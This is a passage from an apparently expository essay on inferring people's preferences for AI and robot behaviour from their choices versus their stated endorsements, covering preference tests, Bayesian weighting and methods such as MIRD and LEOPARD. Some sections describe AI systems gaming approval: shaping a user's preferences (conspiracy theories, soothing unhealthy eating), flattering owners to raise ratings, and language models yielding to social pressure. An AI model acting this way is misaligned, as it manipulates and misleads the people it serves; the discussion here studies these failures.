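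Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* never had to answer an email, so they faced no deadline when they chose. They may have been right that urgency matters to them at work, and the hypothetical choices may have failed to capture it. The paper treats the choices as accurate and the rankings as mistaken, but its experiment can't rule out the reverse for urgency.

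Even the way a person views the behavior could affect their judgment. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people pairs of paths that a wheeled robot could take around obstacles and past a person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, in a flat video from the person's position, and in a flat video from above. Their choices in virtual reality matched those from the overhead video 69.2% of the time and those from the other video 68.6% of the time. Their choices from the two videos matched 67.0% of the time.

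This sounds like a large effect of the display, but ordinary inconsistency could account for all of it. Suppose a person picks the path they really prefer with probability p, whatever the display. Two of their choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so

probability of a match = p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.81 this comes to 69%. If all the pairs are equally hard, as the calculation assumes, a person who slipped about one time in five would produce these figures even if the display made no difference. The two flat views disagreed with each other at least as often as they disagreed with virtual reality, which also suggests that immersion wasn't the main cause. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same display, so the data can't separate slips from an effect of the display.

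The direction of the changes is more suggestive. When people changed their minds between displays, they tended to prefer shorter and straighter paths on the flat screens, and sometimes paths that took the robot closer to the person. de Heuvel and colleagues then trained a separate robot on the choices from each display. In simulation, the virtual reality robot kept an average of at least 1.33 meters from the person, compared with 1.20 meters for the overhead video robot. People may want more space when the robot seems to be coming toward them. But the researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, because they hadn't controlled how the paths in each pair differed.

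The robot couldn't inconvenience or hurt participants in any of the displays, because they had nowhere they needed to be and it couldn't bump into them. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of perspective, but it doesn't measure how much people's approval would change if they had to live with the robot.

### Better questions

A defender of endorsements can reply that each of these failures comes from how the designer asks the question, and that the remedies still rely on endorsements. If self-image is the problem, the designer can ask people to choose between unlabeled behaviors instead of asking what sort of person they are. If people don't know the consequences, the designer can ask again once they do. If they are judging without context, the designer can have them try the behavior on ordinary days, with its usual drawbacks, before asking.

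Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to RLHF in *Position*. They divide people's responses into four kinds: genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, artifacts of a badly designed question, and answers from people who have no view and respond only because someone asked. Political scientists have long studied the last kind. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues.

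A designer should use genuine preferences, interpret improvised ones with caution, fix bad questions, and exclude or give little weight to answers with no view behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues think improvised preferences still have some value. If someone chooses one behavior over another in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference that a learner can reasonably use. The preference becomes a problem if it depends on something irrelevant, such as which behavior was presented first.

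When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't establish that the new verdicts were better. Inconsistent raters may also share a point of view, in which case removing them removes that view.

People answer surveys very differently when "I don't know" is an option, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, but many methods of collecting endorsements force a choice. The participants who judged robot paths had to pick one of each pair before they could continue, so even someone with no preference produced a data point. Adding a "no preference" button would have been one easy improvement.

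Better questions can't remove every error from an endorsement, because consistency checks miss the ones a person makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so answers the wrong question very consistently. A stable but flattering self-image would pass the same checks, and so would a false belief that nothing ever contradicts. Asking again later also takes people's time, and some consequences take years to appear.

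Having a language model make the judgments instead would also cause problems. Wu had 13 language models choose between responses, then put mild social pressure on them to change their minds. The median model gave in 91% of the time.

These limits are reasons to discount particular endorsements, and how much to discount them should depend on how the designer collected them. A thumbs-up at the end of a persuasive conversation is weak evidence of what the person would want on reflection. But these limits don't justify ignoring endorsements in general, or show that the person's behavior is a better guide. The Claude users who regretted their messages had chosen to send them, so their behavior was also a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

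The driver's endorsement would be fair if they gave it after commuting in both cars for several weeks, with the cars unlabeled and real arrival times. If they still chose the cautious car, it probably wouldn't be because they didn't know the consequences or lacked context. They might still be choosing it to flatter themselves, but they would be accepting a longer commute every morning to do so.

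## Test which explanation holds

A passenger may approve of a more cautious car because they have thought it through and prefer it, because approving fits a flattering self-image, because they don't know the car's drawbacks, or because they aren't under the pressures of an ordinary morning when asked. All four explanations predict the same high rating, so collecting more ratings won't separate them. The designer has to change something that would affect approval under only some of the explanations, then see whether approval changes.

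The table shows what each explanation predicts in six such tests, for a passenger who approved of the cautious car after a short ride.

| Test | Considered preference | Flattering self-image | Ignorance of consequences | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare cars without saying whose style each one copies | Still picks the cautious car | Picks it less often than when it has a flattering label | Still picks it | Still picks it |
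| Correct their belief about their own driving and ask again | No change | Moves toward the copy of their own driving | No change | No change |
| Let them commute in the car and bear the delays | Keeps it | Likes it less as the delays add up | Drops it once the delays are clear | Keeps it on relaxed days, drops it on rushed ones |
| Ask again after a delay | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer until they learn the outcome | Answer varies with the day |
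| Offer a binding commitment or a price | Accepts, and refuses the opposite commitment | Approves in words but pays little | Accepts, then regrets it | Accepts only with exceptions |
| Show them the gap and ask which signal to follow | The endorsement | The endorsement, or disputes the record | The endorsement | Depends on the trip |

No single test separates all four explanations, and more than one can be true of the same person. The order of the tests also matters. Once passengers know which car copies them, they can't compare the cars blind. If the designer offers a commitment before passengers have experienced any delays, they may accept it only because they underestimate the delays.

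### Hide the labels, then correct the belief

The designer can run the comparison once with unlabeled cars and once with labels such as "careful style". If the passenger favors the cautious car only when it has the label, they are probably responding to the label.

Self-image can still affect the choice when the labels are hidden. The students in Basu's study rode in unlabeled cars, and many still favored one that they wrongly thought drove like them. So the designer also has to correct the mistake, for example by showing the passenger that they keep a 1.4-second gap to the car ahead while the cautious car keeps 1.8. The passenger then rides in both cars again, knowing which one copies their driving. Someone who chose the cautious car because they thought it drove like them should shift toward the copy, but someone who wanted the extra room has no reason to change.

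Some people change their answer whenever anyone asks twice. A company with many drivers can allow for this by correcting only a random half of them before the second ride. If 40% of the corrected drivers switch and 15% of the others do, the correction accounts for the 25-percentage-point difference.

A switch is more informative than a refusal to switch, because a driver who has just learned that they follow too closely may choose the cautious car to prove that they are careful. That choice has no drawback for them on a test ride, so the next test adds the delays.

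### Let the costs arrive, then ask again

Suppose the passenger commutes in the cautious car for several weeks and arrives ten minutes later than they otherwise would. Under the earlier example's values for comfort and delay, the car is worse by 1.5, so at β = 1 the passenger would choose it on only 18% of mornings. If they choose it on eight mornings out of ten, they must value the comfort more, or mind the delay less, than the designer assumed, because the assumed values would produce a run like that less than once in 20,000 tries.

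The timing of any change also helps distinguish the explanations. A passenger who didn't know about the delays should change their mind soon after discovering them and then stay consistent. If the short ride lacked context, their approval should keep varying with the circumstances, so that they like the car on Sundays and dislike it before an early meeting.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight chatbot users install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a chatbot's answers right after a conversation, and again when they opened an email that seemed to be about the same thing. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received a second rating, 44 hours later on average.

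Trust ratings changed 40 times, and 32 of those changes were downward (p = .045). Relevance ratings changed 54 times, with 18 changes upward. In interviews, participants mostly said they revised their ratings because of what they had learned in the meantime. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on the chatbot's answer, until a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their relevance and accuracy ratings after discussing a school project and then reading several papers.

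The numbers are weak evidence that trust falls with time. The researchers tested five qualities, and even if no rating had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 23% of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't show that the person had acted on the chatbot's answer. The researchers also can't rule out hindsight bias. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more wary of the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them, so the questions themselves may have changed the ratings.

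The interviews are more useful to a designer because new information seems to have changed people's minds more than the passage of time did. A designer should therefore ask twice, first after an interval in which the person has learned nothing new, and again after they have seen the outcome. A change in the first interval suggests mood or temptation, while a change only after the outcome suggests that the person hadn't known the consequences. Waiting doesn't help if the person never learns the outcome, as with the Claude users who kept approving of answers that had misled them.

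### Offer a commitment or a price

Someone who says they want to behave differently is more likely to mean it if they also restrict their own future choices, or pay to do so. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with phone use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and analyzed data from 1,933. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a random 60% could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't immediately raise one when tempted. Most could "snooze" a limit when they reached it, usually after a wait.

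Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% of those who could set them chose at least one tighter than their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group that could set limits spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the control group on six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube. The researchers also offered people various sums of money to give up the limits for three weeks. On average, people valued the limits at $4.20, and 58% would give up at least some money to keep them. The researchers carried out these choices for only about 0.2% of participants, so people's use of the limits is stronger evidence than the dollar amounts.

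Many of these people meant it when they said they wanted to use their phone less. But the 89% overstates how many already wanted such a tool. Beforehand, 42% said they used their phone the right amount, and only 23% were moderately or very interested in limits. The surveys then guided people through choosing limits and encouraged them to use them, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. Still, use was 19 minutes a day lower in the final week, nine weeks after the last guided session.

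The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if they had been applied strictly to people's earlier use. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed the limits. A snooze could be a lapse or a sensible exception, such as when someone needed a browser to find an address. The researchers randomly varied the wait before a snooze took effect, from zero to 20 minutes, and left the results for a separate paper. If most snoozes were lapses, longer waits should have prevented many of them, while someone with a real need might have waited.

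The results also varied a lot between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the time people spent on these apps. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A designer who applied the average to everyone would overcorrect for the people whose self-control problems added little time.

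Accepting a commitment can also mean very little. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues ran a gym experiment with 1,248 people, offering some contracts to go more often and others to go less often. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. They can't all have been protecting a considered plan, and some may have been agreeing with the researchers or choosing carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the phone limits for weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once, and that people who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. This is a good defense of the phone experiment, but a designer who offers a commitment only once can't rely on it.

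People can also sincerely choose a commitment that harms them. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing payments. On average they saved much more, but 55% defaulted and lost money. Those savers may have defaulted because the penalties they chose were too small to overcome their self-control problems.

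A fair version of the test would let the driver lock the car into its cautious style in the evening, for the next day only. The driver would know the next day's plans, so locking it before an early meeting would mean accepting the delay in advance. On other evenings, the car should offer to lock in the copy of the driver's own style. A driver who accepts the first offer and refuses the second is expressing a preference, while one who accepts both may just be agreeable. The lock should have an emergency release, and the designer shouldn't count its use as a change of mind.

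### Show the person the gap

The most direct test is to show the person both signals and ask which one they want the system to follow. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) does this with lotteries. The researchers first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, such as that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. If a person adopted a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them that affected their payment. People then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules, and the researchers showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had adopted.

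People adopted the rules about 85% of the time. When a lottery choice conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left both as they were in just over a third. The experiment also included reversed rules, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C, to check whether people would adopt any rule a researcher offered. People adopted those only about 10% of the time.

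*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) found a similar pattern when 596 students reconsidered hypothetical retirement investments. On average, their choices became more consistent with almost every rule tested.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the lottery data for each of the six rules separately. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two rules, the one about A, B and C and another fairly simple one. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, people who leave a conflict unresolved haven't necessarily accepted it.

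The driver probably can't judge a gap of 0.4 seconds from the number alone. The designer could show two short recordings of the same stretch of road and ask which one the car should follow when it drives. The answers should include "it depends" and "leave both alone", and neither recording should be the default. The designer could also borrow the idea of reversed rules by sometimes proposing a change the driver has no reason to want, such as braking harder at every light. If the driver agrees to that too, their other answers deserve less weight.

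Even a thoughtful answer isn't conclusive, because it is itself another choice, as Bernheim and Rangel observed. It can also rest on the same self-image as the rating. This test is best at revealing missing context, because the driver can explain that they want caution on the way home but not on the way to work.

### The passenger who arrives late

Suppose the designer initially considers the four explanations equally likely. One high rating leaves each at 25%, because they all predict it equally well. The passenger then learns how they actually drive and still wants the cautious car. They also still want it after several weeks of arriving ten minutes late. The designer can roughly estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation, then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

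| Explanation | Chance of keeping the choice after the correction | Chance of keeping it after the delays | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered preference | 0.9 | 0.85 | 51% |
| Flattering self-image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Ignorance of consequences | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Missing context | 0.9 | 0.4 | 24% |

A considered preference is now twice as likely as missing context, the next most likely explanation. The next test should therefore look only at mornings when being late matters. If the passenger would keep the car on those mornings with probability 0.8 under a considered preference, 0.2 under missing context and 0.4 under the other two explanations, then seeing them keep it raises the probability of a considered preference to about 73%.

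Other guesses would give other percentages, but passing these tests provides evidence that a single rating can't, because the passenger has had a chance to abandon a mistaken belief about themselves and has given up their own time for the choice. If they had kept the car only on relaxed days, the learner would have found that it needs two driving styles for this person, which is just as useful to know.

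### When the system produces the endorsement

All six tests assume that the preference exists independently of the system that measures it. If the system created the preference, the person may still pass every test, choosing the behavior blind, paying for it, and asking the system to continue.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but at +100 once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is greater than zero. A system that judges every step by Bob's final preferences will do so even if it plans only one step ahead, because by then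 he approves of the step that changed him.

Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. They argue that standard RLHF resembles this method, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Similarly, a car that learned from ratings might raise them by ending each trip with praise for its owner's carefulness, without driving any better.

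Judging by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem, because it would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one, and it ignores anything people learn later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One option is to allow only actions that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

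They also point out that the numbers alone don't show whether influence is bad. If the −100 were a reluctant pupil's rating of a first piano lesson and the +100 the same pupil's rating a year later, many people would be glad the teacher had persisted.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, nevertheless propose judging a whole course of events partly by the person's final preferences. Their condition, which they call reflective endorsement, can be written as

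D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how strongly those preferences favor some readily available alternative, and ε is the amount of regret the designer will tolerate. The proposal is appealing because people often come to value things that felt costly at the time, and because it would catch a system whose users end up regretting what it did.

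The condition fails as a test if the system shaped θ_T, because a system can satisfy it either by giving people what they will be glad to have had or by changing them until they no longer object. The second may be easier. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up content.

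Kanwal and Tran anticipate some of this and add further conditions. One is that the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. That would rule out Bob's conspiracy theories if they are false, but it might allow the assistant to calm its user as long as it tells her nothing untrue.

Another condition limits how far the system may move people's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. This is the right kind of safeguard, but the formula compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push a driver toward caution or toward aggression could leave the average unchanged and count as having no influence. The formula also adds up the difference over time, so a small but lasting change for the better would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention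 is unsuitable where people's existing preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. The designer then has to decide what the person's preferences should have been, which final preferences were supposed to determine.

If people's final preferences go against what a system did, even though it was trained to win their approval, that is strong evidence that it failed. Their approval is much weaker evidence that it succeeded, because the training could have produced that approval either way.

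Even an honest trial can create some of the approval it measures. In another part of the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to use the six apps less for three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Likewise, after a month in a cautious car, a driver may want it partly because they have grown used to it.

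The designer can limit this problem by collecting evidence that the system couldn't have influenced. Before the trial, the driver could write down what would make them give up the cautious car, such as being late more than once a week. If they are late three times a week and still want it, the designer should ask what changed their mind. The company could also give the car to a random half of its volunteers a few months before the others, and compare how the two groups' preferences change. After the trial, the driver could go back to driving themselves before the final question, for more than three weeks, since the phone results suggest that the effects of habit last longer than that. Someone other than the car should ask that question, and the car shouldn't learn from the answer until the trial is over.

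## Combine the two signals without false confidence

Even after running every test, Alice's robot may not know whether her eating is a habit or her approval of toast is insincere, and it will still have to make her lunch. It can combine the two signals with Bayes' rule, but the simplest form of the rule can turn thirteen weak pieces of evidence into near-certainty.

### Ten meals and three answers

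Suppose Alice takes cake at eight meals out of ten, and says she prefers toast all three times the robot serves her both and asks. As before, the robot considers two equally likely possibilities, that cake is worth 1 more to her than toast or 1 less, so each choice multiplies the odds by e^β in favor of whatever she picked. With β = 1 for her meals, the eight cakes outweigh the two toasts by

e^(8 − 2) = e^6 ≈ 403 to 1.

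With β = 2 for her endorsements, the three answers favor toast by e^(2 × 3) = e^6, which is also about 403 to 1. The two signals cancel, so the robot is back at 50%.

This looks suitably humble, but it depends entirely on the β the designer chose for the endorsements.

| β for endorsements | Combined odds | The robot's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 for cake | 95% cake |
| 2 | Even | 50% |
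| 3 | 20 to 1 for toast | 95% toast |

Alice ate the same meals and gave the same answers in every row. A designer who had never thought hard about whether β should be 1 or 3 would still get a robot that was 95% confident in its conclusion.

### When a signal might be worthless

With a fixed β, the formula assumes that Alice consults her real preference each time and sometimes makes mistakes, independently of her other answers. That assumption fits poorly if she says "toast" because it makes her feel sensible, since the reason for her first answer is probably also the reason for the other two.

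The robot can allow for this. Say there is a 30% chance that her endorsements are pure self-image, so that she would say toast whatever she prefers, and a 70% chance that they follow the formula with β = 2. Someone who prefers toast would then pick it 88.1% of the time, and someone who prefers cake would pick toast 11.9% of the time. The three answers now favor toast by

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.881³) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.119³) ≈ 0.778 / 0.301 ≈ 2.6 to 1.

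Say there is also a 30% chance that her meals are pure habit, so that she would take cake 80% of the time whatever she prefers. If H = 0.8⁸ × 0.2² is the probability of her ten meals under habit, they favor cake by

(0.3H + 0.7 × 0.731⁸ × 0.269²) / (0.3H + 0.7 × 0.269⁸ × 0.731²) ≈ 3.0 to 1.

The odds from each source have fallen from 403:1 to about 3:1. Together they give odds of about 1.2:1 for cake, or a probability of 54%.

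The conclusion is also much less sensitive to β. Raising β for the endorsements from 1 to 3 now moves the answer from 62% cake to 50%, whereas the same change used to move it from 95% cake to 95% toast.

The two 30% figures are guesses too, and they now matter more than β, but a designer can refine them. If tests like hiding the labels or offering a commitment reduced the chance of pure self-image from 30% to 5%, the same three answers would favor toast by about 13.5 to 1, and the robot would be 82% confident in toast.

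### Why asking again doesn't help much

Asking Alice the same question more often does surprisingly little. The table shows how strongly a run of unanimous answers favors toast.

| Answers, all for toast | Odds with β = 2 and no allowance for self-image | Odds with a 30% chance of pure self-image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 485 million to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
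| 30 | About 10²⁶ to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

In the right-hand column, the evidence is strongest after two answers and then weakens. At β = 2, someone who really preferred toast would slip about once in eight answers, so thirty in a row without a slip look more like a reflex than a preference. The odds can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1, however many times she says toast.

Observing more meals doesn't solve this problem. If Alice took cake at 80 meals out of 100, the simple formula would favor cake by e^60 to 1. With a 30% chance of habit, the odds are 1.6 to 1, lower than after ten meals.

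*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyzes this effect in police identity parades. In its model, the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, and a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of parades are biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. At that rate of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. The paper also cites an old rule of Jewish law that freed a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him.

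The robot shouldn't treat repeated answers from one source as independent evidence. If Alice answers the same question thirty times in the same kitchen, most of what could make one answer wrong could make the rest wrong too. An answer she gives in private, or a choice she makes for the following week, could be wrong for different reasons, so it is better evidence than another repeat.

The odds also depend on how the designer models the failure. The calculation assumed that self-image makes Alice say toast every time, so one answer of cake would rule it out. If she said toast nine times out of ten, the odds for toast would rise to e^16, or almost nine million to 1. The robot shouldn't become that confident in toast because she once said cake. If the calculation instead assumed that self-image makes her say toast 90% of the time, the same ten answers would give odds of 3.3 to 1. A designer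 should therefore model each failure loosely enough that a single odd answer can't rule it out.

### Measuring reliability

The robot's designer could also try to measure β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the designer gives people a known goal, watches how well they demonstrate it or pick the better of two behaviors, and fits a separate β to each kind of feedback. The learner then uses those values when it doesn't know the goal.

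Most of their tests used simulated people on small grids. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true value. They also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations, where the controls were deliberately slippery. It made no difference to what the learner inferred from the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, but the result is what one would expect.

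Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. If a person chooses perfectly, their true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. But if they make a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to it under their true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises. If Alice prefers cake but politely says "toast" once, the odds shift in the wrong direction by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3.

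Their advice to guess β low when in doubt is sensible with one signal, but it needs care with two that conflict. Lowering β only for Alice's endorsements, from 2 to 1, made the robot 95% sure of cake. The designer has to be equally cautious about both signals, because being more cautious about one makes the robot more confident in the other.

The best kind of evidence to collect also depends on β. A demonstration can rule out more reward functions than a comparison, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons become more informative when people are very noisy. Someone acting almost at random can demonstrate a huge number of uninformative behaviors, whereas the designer can pick an informative pair for them to compare. So the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons may waste effort when the person struggles with the controls.

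However, calibration mostly measures accidental mistakes, because someone told to aim for a particular goal has little reason to flatter themselves and nothing to tempt them. Fitting β helped with some of the systematic biases that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism about how events will turn out. A β measured this way is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how far to trust the same person in ordinary life.

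Another approach is to infer β from the evidence. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate β and the person's goal together. If the estimate of β is low for every goal the robot considers, the right goal probably isn't among them. In their example, a person keeps pushing the arm down because they want cups carried close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance to the table. The robot can detect that none of the goals it knows explains the pushes, rather than treat them as evidence for one of those goals.

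For Alice, a single β fitted to all thirteen choices is about 0.47, which means she would pick her preferred food only 62% of the time. This is a useful warning, because her meals and her answers are each more consistent than that. The warning disappears if the robot fits a separate β to each signal. It can then conclude either that she prefers cake and her endorsements are random (β = 0), or that she prefers toast, her endorsements are perfect and her meals are random. With the best-fitting β values, her thirteen choices have a probability of 0.00084 under the cake explanation and 0.00098 under the toast explanation, so the data are barely stronger evidence for one than for the other.

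Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can sometimes explain a person's input quite well. For example, flattering answers can be very consistent, so this method would give them a high β.

### Why multiplying fails

So far the robot has weighed only two possibilities. Real reward functions have many parts, so combining conflicting sources can produce an answer that neither supports.

Suppose a driver's own trips suggest a preferred gap of 1.4 seconds and their ratings as a passenger suggest 1.8, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the learner treats the errors as normally distributed and multiplies the probabilities, it estimates that the driver wants 1.6 seconds, with a standard error of 0.035. This combined estimate has less uncertainty than either original estimate, even though it is four of their standard errors away from both.

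Multiplying the probabilities from the two signals is correct if the learner has the right model of how each signal arises. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that when the signals clash because one of the models is wrong, every candidate reward function is very improbable under at least one model, so every product is tiny. The learner then rescales the products to add up to 1, and the result can depend on the far tails of the two models, where nobody had reason to think they were accurate.

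Their alternative leaves open which source is right. It takes one reward function inferred from each source and returns a broad range of reward functions, so that the robot stays unsure where the sources disagree. They set four requirements for that range.

1. It should allow for each source being wrong about different things. If one source is right about how much Alice likes cake and the other is right about toast, the range should include the reward function that takes each value from the right source.

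2. It should include compromises. In their example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours. (The prices are there to keep the arithmetic simple.) Her words point to the $9 flight and her past purchases to the $1 flight, but she might well want one of the two in between, so the assistant should keep them in play and ask.

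3. It should keep what the sources agree on. If both lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.

4. It should be balanced. Each source's preferred behavior should come up about equally often, so that a source doesn't win merely because its numbers are larger.

The first and third requirements conflict because the more a robot trusts what the sources agree on, the less it can allow for both being wrong.

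### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which mixes the behavior that the two reward functions lead to rather than the numbers in them. It builds up the range one reward function at a time.

1. Draw a random proportion b between 0 and 1.

2. Simulate a batch of behavior in which each run follows the first source's reward function with probability b and the second source's otherwise.

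3. Pretend that one person produced the whole batch, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that would produce the same behavior on average.

4. Save that reward function and start again with a new b.

For Alice, a draw of b = 0.7 might produce ten simulated lunches, seven with cake and three with toast. The robot then looks for a reward function under which a noisy chooser takes cake 70% of the time. By the choice formula, that means β·d is about 0.85, a mild preference for cake. Other draws produce preferences ranging from strongly for cake to strongly for toast.

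Mixing behavior preserves what the two sources' behaviors have in common, which adding their reward functions can lose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. Followed separately, the two sources lead the robot to different outcomes that share a feature, but the sum of their reward functions leads it to the third outcome, which lacks that feature. This is a loss if the person cared about the feature. With MIRD, whatever the two behaviors have in common appears in every simulated batch, so every reward function in the range reflects it.

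This also supports a worst-case guarantee. Every reward function in the range produces behavior that, on average, mixes what the two sources recommend. Suppose that, judged by what Alice really wants, a robot that follows her meals would score 2 and a robot that follows her endorsements would score 10. A reward function from the b = 0.7 batch would score 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. No reward function in the range can score below 2, the score of the worse source.

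Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that no method of this kind can guarantee more, but the guarantee is weak. It rules out doing worse than both sources. If both are bad, the robot can be just as bad, and the guarantee doesn't make it likely to follow the better one. The proof also assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features already available to the robot, and that the robot plans with the same level of noise that MIRD used to infer the reward functions.

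### The robot that makes dough and stops

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD in a simulated kitchen on a small grid. The robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps.

The robot's planning rule penalizes steps that close off options. Before each step, the robot calculates how much the step would reduce what it could later achieve under each reward function in the range, averages those losses, and subtracts a multiple of the average from the step's value. Because the penalty applies to single steps rather than whole plans, the robot can start something it might not finish.

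In the main test, one source rewarded only toast and the other only cake. The sensible choice is to make dough, which both foods need, and then stop until it is clear which one Alice wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the test harder by giving toast a value of 1 and cake a value from 0.01 to 0.7. A robot that added the two reward functions made toast every time. Of the seven methods, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to choose a food because its value was larger, and they usually made dough and stopped.

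Sometimes the robot did nothing. If every simulated run in a batch happens to make toast, inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that the person dislikes cake and dough, when the batch shows only that they like toast. A few such reward functions in the range can be enough to stop the robot from making dough.

MIRD can rule out the only option that both sources value. In another test, both sources gave pasta a value of 1, while one gave cake a value of 3 and the other gave toast a value of 3. MIRD again made dough, which used up the flour needed for pasta. An agent following either source would make that source's highest-valued food instead of pasta when it could, so pasta never appeared in the simulated behavior. But if each source had overrated its top food, Alice could have wanted pasta most.

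The variant, called MIRD-IF, keeps the flour. Its simulated runs draw on every combination of the two sources' values, including one in which cake and toast are worth nothing and pasta is worth 1. This protects against more kinds of error but makes the robot more hesitant. The number of combinations also doubles with every feature the sources disagree about, so 20 such features produce more than a million.

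MIRD also doesn't directly account for how much evidence each source had. It starts from two finished reward functions, so ten meals and a thousand could produce the same input. A designer can make it favor one source by changing how it draws b, but that again requires a judgment about which source to trust. Because MIRD preserves what the sources agree on, it will also preserve a mistake they share.

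### Newer methods

Nobody seems to have scaled MIRD to realistic problems. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* says that it requires a lot of computation, since it has to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for every reward function in the range, and that it works only in small environments with simple reward functions. The paper instead proposes LEOPARD, which turns all feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks one behavior above another, and a demonstration ranks what the person did above what the system currently does. A neural network then learns a reward function that fits all the rankings at once.

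LEOPARD beat two existing ways of combining demonstrations with comparisons in all four simulated tasks, but the best mix of feedback varied by task. Demonstrations alone did best in two, demonstrations plus comparisons in a third, and a mix that also included examples of what not to do in the fourth.

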